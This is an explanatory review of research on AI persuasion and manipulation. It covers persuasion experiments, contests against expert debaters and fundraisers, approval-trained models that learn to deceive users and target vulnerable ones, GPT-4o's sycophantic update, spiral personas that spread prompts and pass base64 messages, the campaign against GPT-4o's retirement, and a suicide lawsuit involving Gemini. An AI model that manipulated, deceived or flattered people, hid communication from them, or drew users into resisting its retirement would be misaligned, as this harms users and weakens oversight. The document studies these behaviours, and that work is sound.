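The changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was given the facts prompt, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version's share was also 12.5 percentage points lower than the August 2024 version's. For the two Llama models, the reward model lowered the share by about 2 points. Imitation, which hadn't made them more persuasive, raised it by about 5 points.

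Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more accurate. But larger models were not always more accurate overall. In one experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same as for the small Llama, and the much older GPT-3.5 was more accurate than both.

False claims did not seem to persuade better than accurate ones, even though they can be as convenient as the speaker likes. When the researchers told the large Llama to use made-up information, it made slightly more inaccurate claims than it did with the ordinary facts prompt, but was no more persuasive. In the rest of the data too, inaccurate claims gave no extra benefit once the researchers had taken the total number of claims into account. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product of making so many claims, since a model that has to produce 25 in a few minutes may run out of good ones.

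To see how persuasive the models could be, the researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations with the most promising combinations of model, prompt and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. Each conversation contained about 22 claims, more than most people could check while still talking, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. A person who changes their mind after such a conversation has been misled to some extent, even if nobody told the model to lie.

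### How much ability a change of opinion takes

The small Llama moved opinions by about 6 points without any persuasion training, roughly two-thirds as far as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o did. It is nowhere near general intelligence and was already a weak model at the time of the experiment. The 500-million-weight Qwen model had almost no effect, so fluent-looking text is not quite enough to persuade people. Between those two sizes, models seem to become able to stay on the subject, argue consistently for one side and produce relevant claims on demand, which is what this task needs.

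This is still a broader ability than Cicero's. A model has to know something about hundreds of issues, and it gets that knowledge from the same general training that lets it write recipes and computer code. But broad knowledge is much easier to acquire than the long-range planning and reliable judgement that the shop-running agents lacked.

*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes an even smaller system from 2022, which solicited donations using models with no more than 500 million weights and achieved a donation rate of 67%. That rate means little without knowing how many people would have donated anyway. Unlike the small Qwen model, the system was specialised for its task. The paper also cites evidence that larger models within a family are substantially more persuasive, which agrees with the results for the models that had identical post-training.

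Nobody appears to have repeated the size comparison with the leading models of 2026, which are far more capable than any model in these experiments. The newer models may have persuasive abilities that depend on general intelligence and that no model had in spring 2025. The older results can't rule this out, because they show only that a model can change opinions without such abilities.

The setting also favoured the models. Participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to sit through a dense political argument with a chatbot in their own time. Akbulut and colleagues point out that most of the research concerns public policy and people in the US and UK.

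The main limitation of these experiments is that they measured stated opinions, not cooperation. Changes of opinion were a poor guide to signatures in the 2026 petition experiments, so the slope of 1.59 points can't be applied even to signing a petition. Applying it to favours that cost someone money or put them at risk is harder still. People who do such favours for a chatbot have often been talking to it for weeks or months, whereas the conversations in these experiments lasted about nine minutes.

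## The 2026 contests: AI against champion debaters and professional fundraisers

The 2025 experiments mostly compared models with one another. In 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and seven colleagues compared leading models with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The paper reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. AI systems and human persuaders competed to change opinions in three of them and to raise money for a charity in the fourth. The researchers preregistered all four, meaning they put their planned analyses on record before collecting the data.

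### The human persuaders

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age, before and after a typed conversation of about 14 minutes. Each participant's randomly assigned partner was an AI instructed to persuade with facts, a human persuader, or, as a control, an AI that discussed something non-political. Nobody told participants whether their partner was a person.

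The first experiment had three groups of human persuaders. The laypeople came from Prolific, a website for paid studies. The tournament winners had got through four rounds of an online persuasion contest, in which they learned only whether they had advanced. The elite debaters had competed at world championships. They chose their own issues, did research beforehand, had about an hour and a half of practice conversations, and could earn bonuses of £1,000.

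In the second experiment, debaters returned with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at key moments. The third experiment involved 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They earned £140 an hour, competed for prizes and received the issues a week in advance.

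| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | No selection for skill | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | Four selection rounds | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Research and practice conversations | 4.6 |
| Coached elite debaters | Practice against the AI, with feedback | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | Long careers and a week's notice | 5.9 |

The human persuaders also had an effect. The canvassers, for example, moved opinions by 6.9 points compared with the control group. But the elite debaters were only 3.6 points more persuasive than the laypeople, which is less than the gap between the debaters and the AI. Coaching narrowed that gap by about half a point.

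Even the best individual persuaders don't seem to have been better than the AI. Only three of the 318 individual estimates were significantly above the AI's, whereas chance alone would have produced about 16 if every persuader had been exactly as good as the AI. The AI also led on all ten issues, and its lead was larger among people who initially favoured the policy less.

### Speed, length and the number of claims

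The second experiment also included a slowed-down AI. The researchers wanted its messages to match those of the debaters in the first experiment, which averaged 51 words and took 92 seconds to arrive. Delaying a message is easy, but models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers therefore set a new target length each day:

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

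Here $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of the conversations already collected. A model that had averaged 61 words by the halfway point would get a new target of 41, to bring its final average to 51.

With these limits, the AI lost its lead and was about as persuasive as the coached debaters. The researchers assigned participants to the slowed AI at random, so this is good evidence that the AI's advantage came from writing more text in less time. Speed doesn't explain all of the AI's skill, though, because the slowed version still matched coached champion debaters.

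The contest's rules made speed especially important. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep human persuaders from using AI-generated text, and the persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. A real campaigner could paste in a prepared answer, so the AI's lead might be smaller outside the experiment.

The researchers think speed makes the AI more persuasive because it lets the AI make more checkable claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation and the slowed AI about 12. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the remaining difference between AI and people was too small to distinguish from zero. Participants' ratings of their partners also fit this explanation. Slowing the AI lowered its scores for strong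 arguments and for teaching people something by about 12 points each, but lowered its scores for being enjoyable and understanding by only 6 or 7.

This correlation can't show that the claims themselves persuaded people. A conversation with three times as many claims also contains more words, examples and answers to objections, and the person reading it may conclude that their partner knows the subject. The speed limit changed all of these at once. The 89% also describes averages for whole groups, so the number of claims may predict the result of a single conversation much less well.

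In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested the role of facts more directly. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed, had a model argue against it, and removed one feature of the conversation at a time. Telling the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning substantially reduced its effect. Telling participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did replacing the conversation with a single message written for that person.

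Halving the length of the model's replies also made no clear difference, which counts against the idea that the quantity of facts matters most. The two results may be compatible, because Costello and colleagues had asked each person why they believed the theory, so a model with fewer words could still answer those reasons. Someone with a general view on pensions may have no single reason that a few facts could refute. The short-reply group in Costello and colleagues' experiment also had only 137 people, and they had planned the group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller drop. Both experiments suggest that facts matter more than charm when an AI tries to change an opinion, but how many facts it needs probably depends on the topic.

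As in the 2025 experiments, claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. In the contests, inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with participants' feeling that they had learned a lot. These are again only associations, since nobody randomly assigned true and false claims to participants. Participants probably had no time to check the claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

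### Raising money

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an opinion without giving anything up. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Participants talked for about ten minutes with one of 18 AppcoUK canvassers or with Claude Opus 4.6, or had a control conversation. They then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The researchers told Claude to use concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

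Claude obtained 14.7 pence more per £1 than the canvassers and was more than three times as effective as they were, measured against the control group. An earlier version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reported a gap of 10.8 pence. In that version, the canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence over the control group, with a margin of error that extended down to zero, so they did little better than a chat about something else. They may well be much better at raising money in person, where a donor can see and hear them.

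The same version reports that the share of people who gave anything was 6 percentage points higher with Claude than with the canvassers. The rest of the gap came from larger gifts.

It isn't clear that claims explain this result. No slowed-down AI took part in the fourth experiment, and participants rated Claude above the canvassers on all seven persuasion methods they were asked about, including six it had no instructions to use. The largest differences were in helping people make a concrete plan to give and in leading them through a series of growing commitments. However, people who had just given generously may have rated their partner more highly on everything.

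### Opinions and actions

The same research group's petition experiments, published two months earlier, give another reason not to assume that facts raised the money. Effects on opinions and effects on signing were uncorrelated across models and instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues also asked participants how much they had learned. In the first petition experiment, the conditions in which people reported learning more also changed opinions more, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation between learning and signing was −0.15, which is indistinguishable from zero.

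Strategies that turned a general intention into a particular act did somewhat better. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would sign raised the signing rate by 21.2 percentage points, and building up from shared values to a pledge raised it by 20.6, compared with 16.2 for facts about the issue. Claude's instructions in the donation contest were closer to another strategy from the petition experiments, explaining what one person's action would accomplish.

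This is consistent with the AI's success at both tasks in the contests. A system can be good at both changing minds and getting people to act, even if the instructions that most improve one skill do little for the other.

The petition experiments also measured several smaller favours. In the first experiment, participants who had talked with a persuasive AI gave an average of 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition, and 12 pence more when the bonus was £2 or £4. They could also raise money for it by clicking on a screen up to 100 times. The AI's persuasion added only 2.3 clicks on average, and the effect was not statistically significant when the child poverty petition was excluded. This tedious task is closer than signing a petition to most of the help an AI might need.

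How the AI asks seems to matter less than whether it asks at all. The eight strategies in the second petition experiment all increased signing by similar amounts. *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) compares chatbots that asked for donations while sounding optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. Pessimism only slightly affected how much people gave.

### How long the effects lasted

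All participants were invited to a follow-up survey in September 2026, about ten months after most conversations in the first two experiments and about five months after those in the third. The AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, or roughly 15% of its original size. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In a follow-up, participants from the donation experiment received another £1 and decided again how much to give. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, so it is weaker evidence than the original results.

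Even a 1.9-point effect months later suggests that participants hadn't merely told the researchers what they seemed to want to hear, since they would have had little reason to keep doing so. If the AI's long, rapid messages had left people no time to think, one might also expect its lead to fade faster than the human persuaders' effect, but it didn't.

Shorter follow-ups can make effects look more durable. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) reports that conversations with an AI made people readier to accept that they might be wrong, and that the effect hadn't faded after two weeks. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) describes a chatbot that argued for duty-based ethics. Its effect on 60 people had partly worn off after two weeks but was still well above the starting level. These experiments measured different attitudes,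 so their results aren't directly comparable with those of the contests, but two weeks is too short to tell whether a change will last for most of a year.

The fading matters less when an AI needs help only once, because losing interest in the cause later doesn't undo a donation or a signed form. An AI that needed a person's help for months would have to keep persuading them, and none of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

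### From paid conversations to everyday use

Every participant in the contests had agreed to sit through a conversation for pay. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if political campaigns and intelligence agencies had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of them. Covert campaigns are hard to detect, so their apparent absence is only modest evidence against such access.

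Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) report firmer evidence from a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, some participants' chatbots received hidden instructions to argue against their user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Other participants used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy.

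The single paid conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved them by 0.034. In a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the conversation would produce a shift of 21 percentage points and the hidden persuasion a shift of about one. The paid conversation worked much as it had in earlier experiments, but the effect nearly vanished when the chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade.

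The chatbot found few openings to raise basic income, doing so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to hidden persuasion never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the home screen. When the chatbot did mention the policy, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. That may be why the views of people who received the hidden message also shifted very little, by an estimated 0.068 standard deviations.

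Even with this restraint, participants with the altered chatbot were slightly more likely to find it biased and slightly less willing to go on using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments with paid conversations probably overstate the danger to democracies. Their result is less reassuring about a chatbot that asks for something outright. They had told theirs to mention the policy in passing, at most once in a relevant session, but a chatbot can ask for a favour without waiting for the user to bring up economics.

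The contests also tested only one form of persuasion. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, considers it surprisingly hard to know how persuasive current systems are, and counts building relationships, capturing attention and changing what whole groups take for granted as parts of persuasive ability. A typed debate between strangers involves little of this. People can also use their voice, standing and obvious sincerity when they persuade face to face, and none of the experiments measured how an AI would compare.

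The favours also cost participants little, and none was for the AI. Participants gave part of a bonus they had just received to a well-known charity that the researchers had chosen. Someone who agrees to give 50 pence to Save the Children might still refuse to rent a server for a chatbot, and would have good reason to be suspicious of such a request.

The AI and the human persuaders were strangers to their audiences, which may have limited them both. Messages from someone a person knows can be unusually effective, and the contests' researchers warn that an AI might not beat a persuader whom the audience already trusts. A chatbot that has become a friend could have the same advantage. In the field experiment, participants who trusted the chatbot before the hidden persuasion started were moved by 0.060 standard deviations, compared with 0.021 for the others, but the difference could easily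 be chance. Participants had also used the chatbot for only a month, mostly for practical tasks such as planning trips and checking facts, so the experiment did not show how persuasive a chatbot would be to someone who regularly confides in it.

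## GPT-4o: training on user approval, and the users who acted for the chatbot

In the field experiment by Velez and colleagues, the chatbot had hidden instructions to persuade. A chatbot can also become manipulative without such instructions if its developer trains it to win users' approval. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model and simulated users. In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar approval signal to the training of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting version within days. That year some of GPT-4o's users posted its writings, copied its personas to other chatbots and campaigned to stop OpenAI from retiring it.

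### How a model learned to manipulate the users it worked on

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a Meta model with 8 billion weights that had already had safety training. They then repeated a short cycle:

1. The model talked with simulated users, whose situations Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written in advance.
2. A language model playing the user rated each reply. In most settings, this was another copy of the same Llama.
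3. The researchers gave the best-rated conversations a thumbs-up and the worst-rated a thumbs-down.
4. They adjusted the model's weights to make approved replies more likely and disapproved ones less likely.
5. They returned to step 1 with the adjusted model, and stopped when its ratings no longer rose.

The model's replies varied at random, and training reinforced the ones users liked. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds, although nobody had told the model to manipulate anyone.

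The model learned different habits in different settings. When users of a therapy chatbot wrote that they longed to take drugs, steal or hurt somebody, it learned to encourage them. When a booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see, it learned to report that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. When people were wondering whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks. It also learned to agree with users' political views, however extreme.

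Because most people probably wouldn't thank a therapist for encouraging them to steal, Williams and colleagues also tested a version of the therapy setting in which only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of these users implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The other 98% were independent and rewarded good advice. The trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate advice, even when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

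Some simple arithmetic shows why such a small minority is enough. If a share $p$ of users reward harmful encouragement, the model's average approval is

$$R = p \, r_1(a_1) + (1-p) \, r_2(a_2)$$

Here $a_1$ is the reply the model gives to those users and $a_2$ the reply it gives to everyone else, while $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the ratings these replies earn. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it has to give both the same reply, and good advice earns the higher average when $p$ is 0.02. A model that can distinguish them can choose the two replies separately, so it gains by encouraging the vulnerable users, however few they are.

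The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried had limited success. The harmful behaviour persisted even when ordinary safety examples made up 75% of the training data. These examples did improve the model's scores on standard tests, so they could make a harmful model look safer. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to remove conversations it classified as harmful before the model trained on them. This often helped, but in the therapy setting the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that the filter let through. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

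Public tests for sycophancy and toxic language often missed the problem too. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model scored the same after training as before.

Williams and colleagues also let a trained model write out private reasoning before it replied. The model almost always justified harmful replies as being for the user's own good, and it quite often discussed deceiving users for their benefit. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so the researchers don't treat it as proof that the model intended to manipulate anyone.

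The experiment's main weakness is that it used simulated users, who may be gullible in ways that real people are not. In the setting about trying something harmful, every simulated user who tried it had a good experience, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. They argue that the result still matters as long as a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which seems plausible. They also cite another study, in which training on people's approval led models to mislead real people about whether the models' answers were correct.

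The model needed little ability to manipulate people. It was the same size as the small Llama in the 2025 persuasion experiments, and its training took into account only the next one or two replies. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase significantly. The trial and error took place during training, so the finished model could manipulate people without planning each conversation.

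### The April 2025 update

OpenAI explained what had gone wrong with GPT-4o in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In post-training, several reward signals scored GPT-4o's responses for correctness, safety and user approval, among other things. The weight given to each signal shaped the model's eventual behaviour.

In an update rolled out on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT. It also changed how memory was used and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

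OpenAI's checks before release hadn't caught this. The automated tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new version liked it. None of the tests specifically measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI went with the users' reactions, which it later called the wrong decision. OpenAI had seen the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's hidden instructions that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

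This closely resembles what Williams and colleagues had found in simulation five months earlier, but user approval was only one of OpenAI's training signals, and the company says that this signal "likely" amplified the shift, not that it caused it. OpenAI also doesn't report testing whether GPT-4o treated suggestible users differently. The trial with a small group of users wouldn't have revealed such a difference, because it measured overall reactions. If a model gives good advice to 98 people and harmful encouragement to two who enjoy it, all 100 may rate it highly.

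### Spiral personas

In September 2025, the forum post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described users who seemed to be working on behalf of their chatbots. Lopez had set out to learn what chatbots were doing with users who had become delusional. She read through hundreds and perhaps thousands of accounts, mostly on Reddit, and did so by hand in case an AI assistant sabotaged the search.

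Lopez concluded that delusion was only a small part of a wider pattern. Chatbots, usually GPT-4o, had adopted personas that wrote constantly about spirals, recursion and their own awakening, and users were helping these "spiral personas" spread. Many cases seemed fairly benign to her, but she thought most of the personas did some harm by reinforcing false beliefs.

In a typical case, a user announced in April 2025 that their chatbot had "awakened". By May the user was posting the persona's manifestos in forums about AI sentience and had largely stopped writing about anything else. User and persona called themselves a "dyad", and the relationship often became romantic. Around June they began a project together, and by July some accounts posted almost nothing that a person had written. Users did several kinds of work for the personas:

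- They spread "seeds", which are short prompts designed to bring out a similar persona in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few on GPT-5, and about half of them worked.
- They saved "spores", which are files describing one persona in enough detail to recreate it later.
- They moved personas to other companies' models, often apparently at the chatbot's suggestion.
- They set up forums and websites, and posted manifestos, many of them explicitly meant to end up in the training text of future models.
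- They campaigned for AI rights, often with very similar lists of demands.
- They carried messages between personas. One pair of chatbots switched to base64, an encoding that people can't easily read, so their users probably no longer knew what they were passing on.

These actions served the personas' stated aims, so they count as cooperation. They were also more varied than anything in the persuasion experiments, and nobody had paid for them.

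It is harder to say whether an AI was recruiting people for itself, but spiral personas come closer to showing an aim that persists across separate conversations than LaMDA did in its interview with Blake Lemoine. Lopez found that people with very different interests ended up posting about the same themes. Some were upset to see their insights elsewhere and thought somebody had stolen them, which suggests that the themes had arisen separately. She also sees a link with Anthropic's Claude models, which tend to drift into spiritual language when two copies talk to each other. Some of the themes may therefore come from the models rather than their users.

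But many of the conversations weren't independent of each other. In the few transcripts Lopez found, users had often begun with a seed from the internet. Users also read each other's manifestos and could paste them into their own chats. As with LaMDA, many conversations with neutral openings would be a better test.

Lopez found almost no such cases before January 2025, a few over the next few months, and a sudden rise at the start of April. The sycophantic update came about three weeks later, so it can't have started the rise. Lopez suspects an earlier update, released on 27 March. The March version of GPT-4o was also unusually persuasive in the 2025 experiments, but those concerned political opinions, so this may be a coincidence. On 10 April, OpenAI also let ChatGPT draw on past conversations. Users said this helped their personas develop, but it too came slightly too late to explain the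 initial rise.

### Believers, players and text that spreads

Lopez looked for accounts that fitted a pattern and had no list of ChatGPT users to sample, so her search can't show what share of users met such a persona. It is also weak evidence about who is susceptible. She names heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism as the strongest predictors, but she didn't compare these users with other people on the same forums. Most of the cases involved GPT-4o, but this is less striking given that, by the figures Lopez used, it also handled about 65% of ChatGPT's queries.

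Some users may have been role-playing or making art. They published poems, pictures and messages made entirely of symbols, and Lopez wonders whether to describe some of the personas' plans for a new civilisation as a role-playing game. She thinks most of the users took the ideas at least somewhat seriously. Their behaviour partly supports this, since many kept posting after forums removed their messages, and many grieved when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Their sincerity may not matter much to the spread of the personas, because a seed posted as fiction works as well as one posted by a believer.

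One commenter objected that calling the personas parasites left out the users' reasons for helping. A user who believes a chatbot is sentient and in trouble might post strange texts for it out of ordinary, if misguided, altruism. The commenter compared Lopez's approach to describing Christianity as a text that infects people, without mentioning what Christians believe. Another reader welcomed the approach because such ideas can spread whether or not they are true. The first commenter replied that nobody can predict which ideas will spread without knowing why people pass them on.

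Lopez answered that a relationship can be parasitic even if the host is happy and has good motives. She also thinks many users acted partly out of an inflated sense of importance, which the chatbot had "seeded and reinforced". Another commenter thought the chatbots had more likely strengthened grandiose ideas the users already had. Public posts can't settle this, because they rarely show what users believed before the conversations began.

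The personas' behaviour doesn't have to be intentional either. Lopez considers whether they are friends with human-like wishes, parasites, or enemies preparing a takeover, and thinks mostly unplanned parasitism is the most likely explanation. The forum post *Persona Parasitology* develops this idea, arguing that what reproduces is a pattern of text and ideas, and that the persona is more like a symptom. Chatbots produce many different texts, and users share some of them. Some of these lead other people to create similar personas, whose texts spread in turn. Over time, the texts that are best at getting people to pass them on become more common, much as a chain letter can spread without having any wishes.

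On this account, a persona's apparent kindness is weak evidence of whether the pattern behind it is harmful. Text that depends on a long private relationship should become fairly mild, because the user has to be able to keep coming back. Text that spreads through public posts can do more harm, since the user has to function only long enough to post it. Manifestos aimed at future training data could be worse still, because they no longer depend on the user once they are online.

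The post predicts that distinct variants will develop for these different routes, and says that personas that still look uniform in late 2026 will count against strong selection. Single personas that kept using several routes would also count against the theory. The personas Lopez found in 2025 often did this, so they would need to have become more specialised since then. Checking this would take another search like hers, preferably with a defined sample. The post also lists reasons the comparison with biology could fail. Text can be recombined more freely than genes, companies replace the models every few months, and a language model may be able to adapt its approach deliberately.

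Selection is a better explanation of how the personas could spread than of where they came from. The rise in April took only weeks, which left time for few rounds of copying. A commenter on the post suggests an origin closer to what Williams and colleagues found. Vague spiritual writing is common in training text and holds some people's attention very well, so a model rewarded for engagement or approval could learn to produce it whenever a conversation turns toward spiritual topics. The commenter doubts that GPT-4o could have learned to reshape a user's personality over months, because OpenAI would have had to reward it for results across many conversations. This explanation is plausible, but OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to test it.

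### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

A much larger group of users tried to stop OpenAI from withdrawing GPT-4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The posts were in 38 languages and came from 6,270 accounts.

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without a transition period, as the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noted. During the launch presentation, the company had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose author wrote that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that subscribers would get the model back and that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide how long to keep it.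 On 12 August it became available by default to all paying users. Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users*.

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) examined 1,482 English-language posts from 381 accounts during those days. About 27% expressed an attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for work or similar tasks. One user, who called the chatbot Rui, wrote that without GPT-4o "he's not Rui". Posts that complained about a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (28% compared with 15%), but not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal.

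OpenAI kept GPT-4o for another six months, but users didn't always get the model they had selected. In September 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed that the system could switch to a different model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. This led to a new petition. On 6 November an OpenAI employee called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and wrote, "I hope it dies soon." The same month, seven lawsuits alleged that GPT-4o manipulated users' emotions over long conversations.

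OpenAI also told developers in November that it would end their access to the version of GPT-4o most like the one in ChatGPT in February 2026. It had not set a date for removing GPT-4o from ChatGPT, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that newer models had become warmer and easier to customise, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Campaigners objected that the system kept switching people to GPT-5 and that free users couldn't select GPT-4o at all. If ChatGPT had 190 million daily users, the figure Lopez used in 2025, 0.1% would be 190,000 people.

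The campaign grew quickly after the announcement. The *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained that two weeks was not plenty of notice. Some users built their own versions of GPT-4o, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The petition *Save GPT-4o* (2026) asked OpenAI to release the model publicly and pointed out that Anthropic had promised to preserve the weights of its retired models.

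OpenAI retired GPT-4o on the planned date. On 28 February, just over 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside its San Francisco headquarters, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI).

Wu sorted the posts with the help of GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model. About 22,900 of them gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes to it. The shares below add up to more than 100% because a post could give two reasons.

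| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Conversational style and quality of responses | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

These figures describe the most vocal users, since each account posted about ten times on average. They still show that the campaign included people who did not see GPT-4o as a friend.

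The campaigners' demands have since become more modest. In July 2026 a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI to release the weights of the March 2025 version, or at least to promise not to delete them. QbitAI reported that OpenAI had not responded. The main petition, which dates from April 2025, had 23,930 signatures by 11 October. Developers can still use two older versions of GPT-4o, which OpenAI plans to shut down on 14 January 2027.

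### Attachment and persuasion

Lopez writes that GPT-4o "inspired a successful campaign" for its return in August 2025, and doubts that this was just luck. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) repeats a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, users could come to defend a model without any request from it.

That would be a form of influence, but not the same as persuading people to act. People also defend products that have never talked to them. Lai compares #keep4o with campaigns against changes at Twitter, Reddit and TikTok. Someone who liked GPT-4o's style or had built a business around it had their own reasons to protest. GPT-4o persuaded them only if it wrote something that changed what they thought or did about its retirement. Neither Lai nor Wu examined users' conversations with GPT-4o, so their studies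 can't show how often this happened.

The same distinction determines which actions count as cooperation with an AI. A user who posts a persona's demand for rights because the persona suggested it is cooperating with the AI, but a user who cancels a subscription because the new model seems cold is not, though both may use the same hashtag. To tell the two apart, a researcher could collect volunteers' chat records and check whether users whose chatbot had asked for help were more likely to campaign than equally devoted users whose chatbot had not.

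Training on approval makes the distinction less clear. If users reward warmth, the training may produce a model that people are reluctant to lose, even if it never mentions its own retirement. This isn't necessarily manipulation. Many users said GPT-4o comforted them or helped them work, and some were probably right to value it. The case for calling it manipulation is stronger if a chatbot convinced a lonely person that it was conscious and would die without their help.

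OpenAI's decisions look like ordinary business decisions. It gave in to protests in August 2025, when many paying customers complained, and refused in 2026, when it could say that hardly anyone still chose the model. But the first protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for six more months. That would have been a useful result for an AI that wanted to keep running, and it required no long-range planning by GPT-4o. The campaigners mostly gave their time, signatures and public support, and risked far less than Jonathan Gavalas did when he tried to fetch a body for Google's Gemini.

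## Gemini and Jonathan Gavalas: a man who tried to fetch a body for an AI

In late September 2025 Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Jupiter, Florida, told Google's chatbot Gemini that he had gone to a storage centre near Miami International Airport, armed with knives. He had come to believe that Gemini was conscious, that it was his wife and that it was being held captive. He expected a truck to bring a humanoid robot that Gemini could use as a body. No truck came, and on 2 October he died by suicide.

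### The lawsuit and the chat logs

Gavalas worked with his father, Joel, in the family's debt-relief business. About two weeks after his son's death, Joel found the conversations with Gemini on his son's computer. They filled some 2,000 printed pages. On 4 March 2026, Joel sued Google and its parent company, Alphabet, in a federal court in California for wrongful death and defective design. IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life* reports that the complaint is 42 pages long, so it can quote only a small part of the logs. Miami Herald's *Lawsuit* notes that the complaint doesn't provide full transcripts or context.

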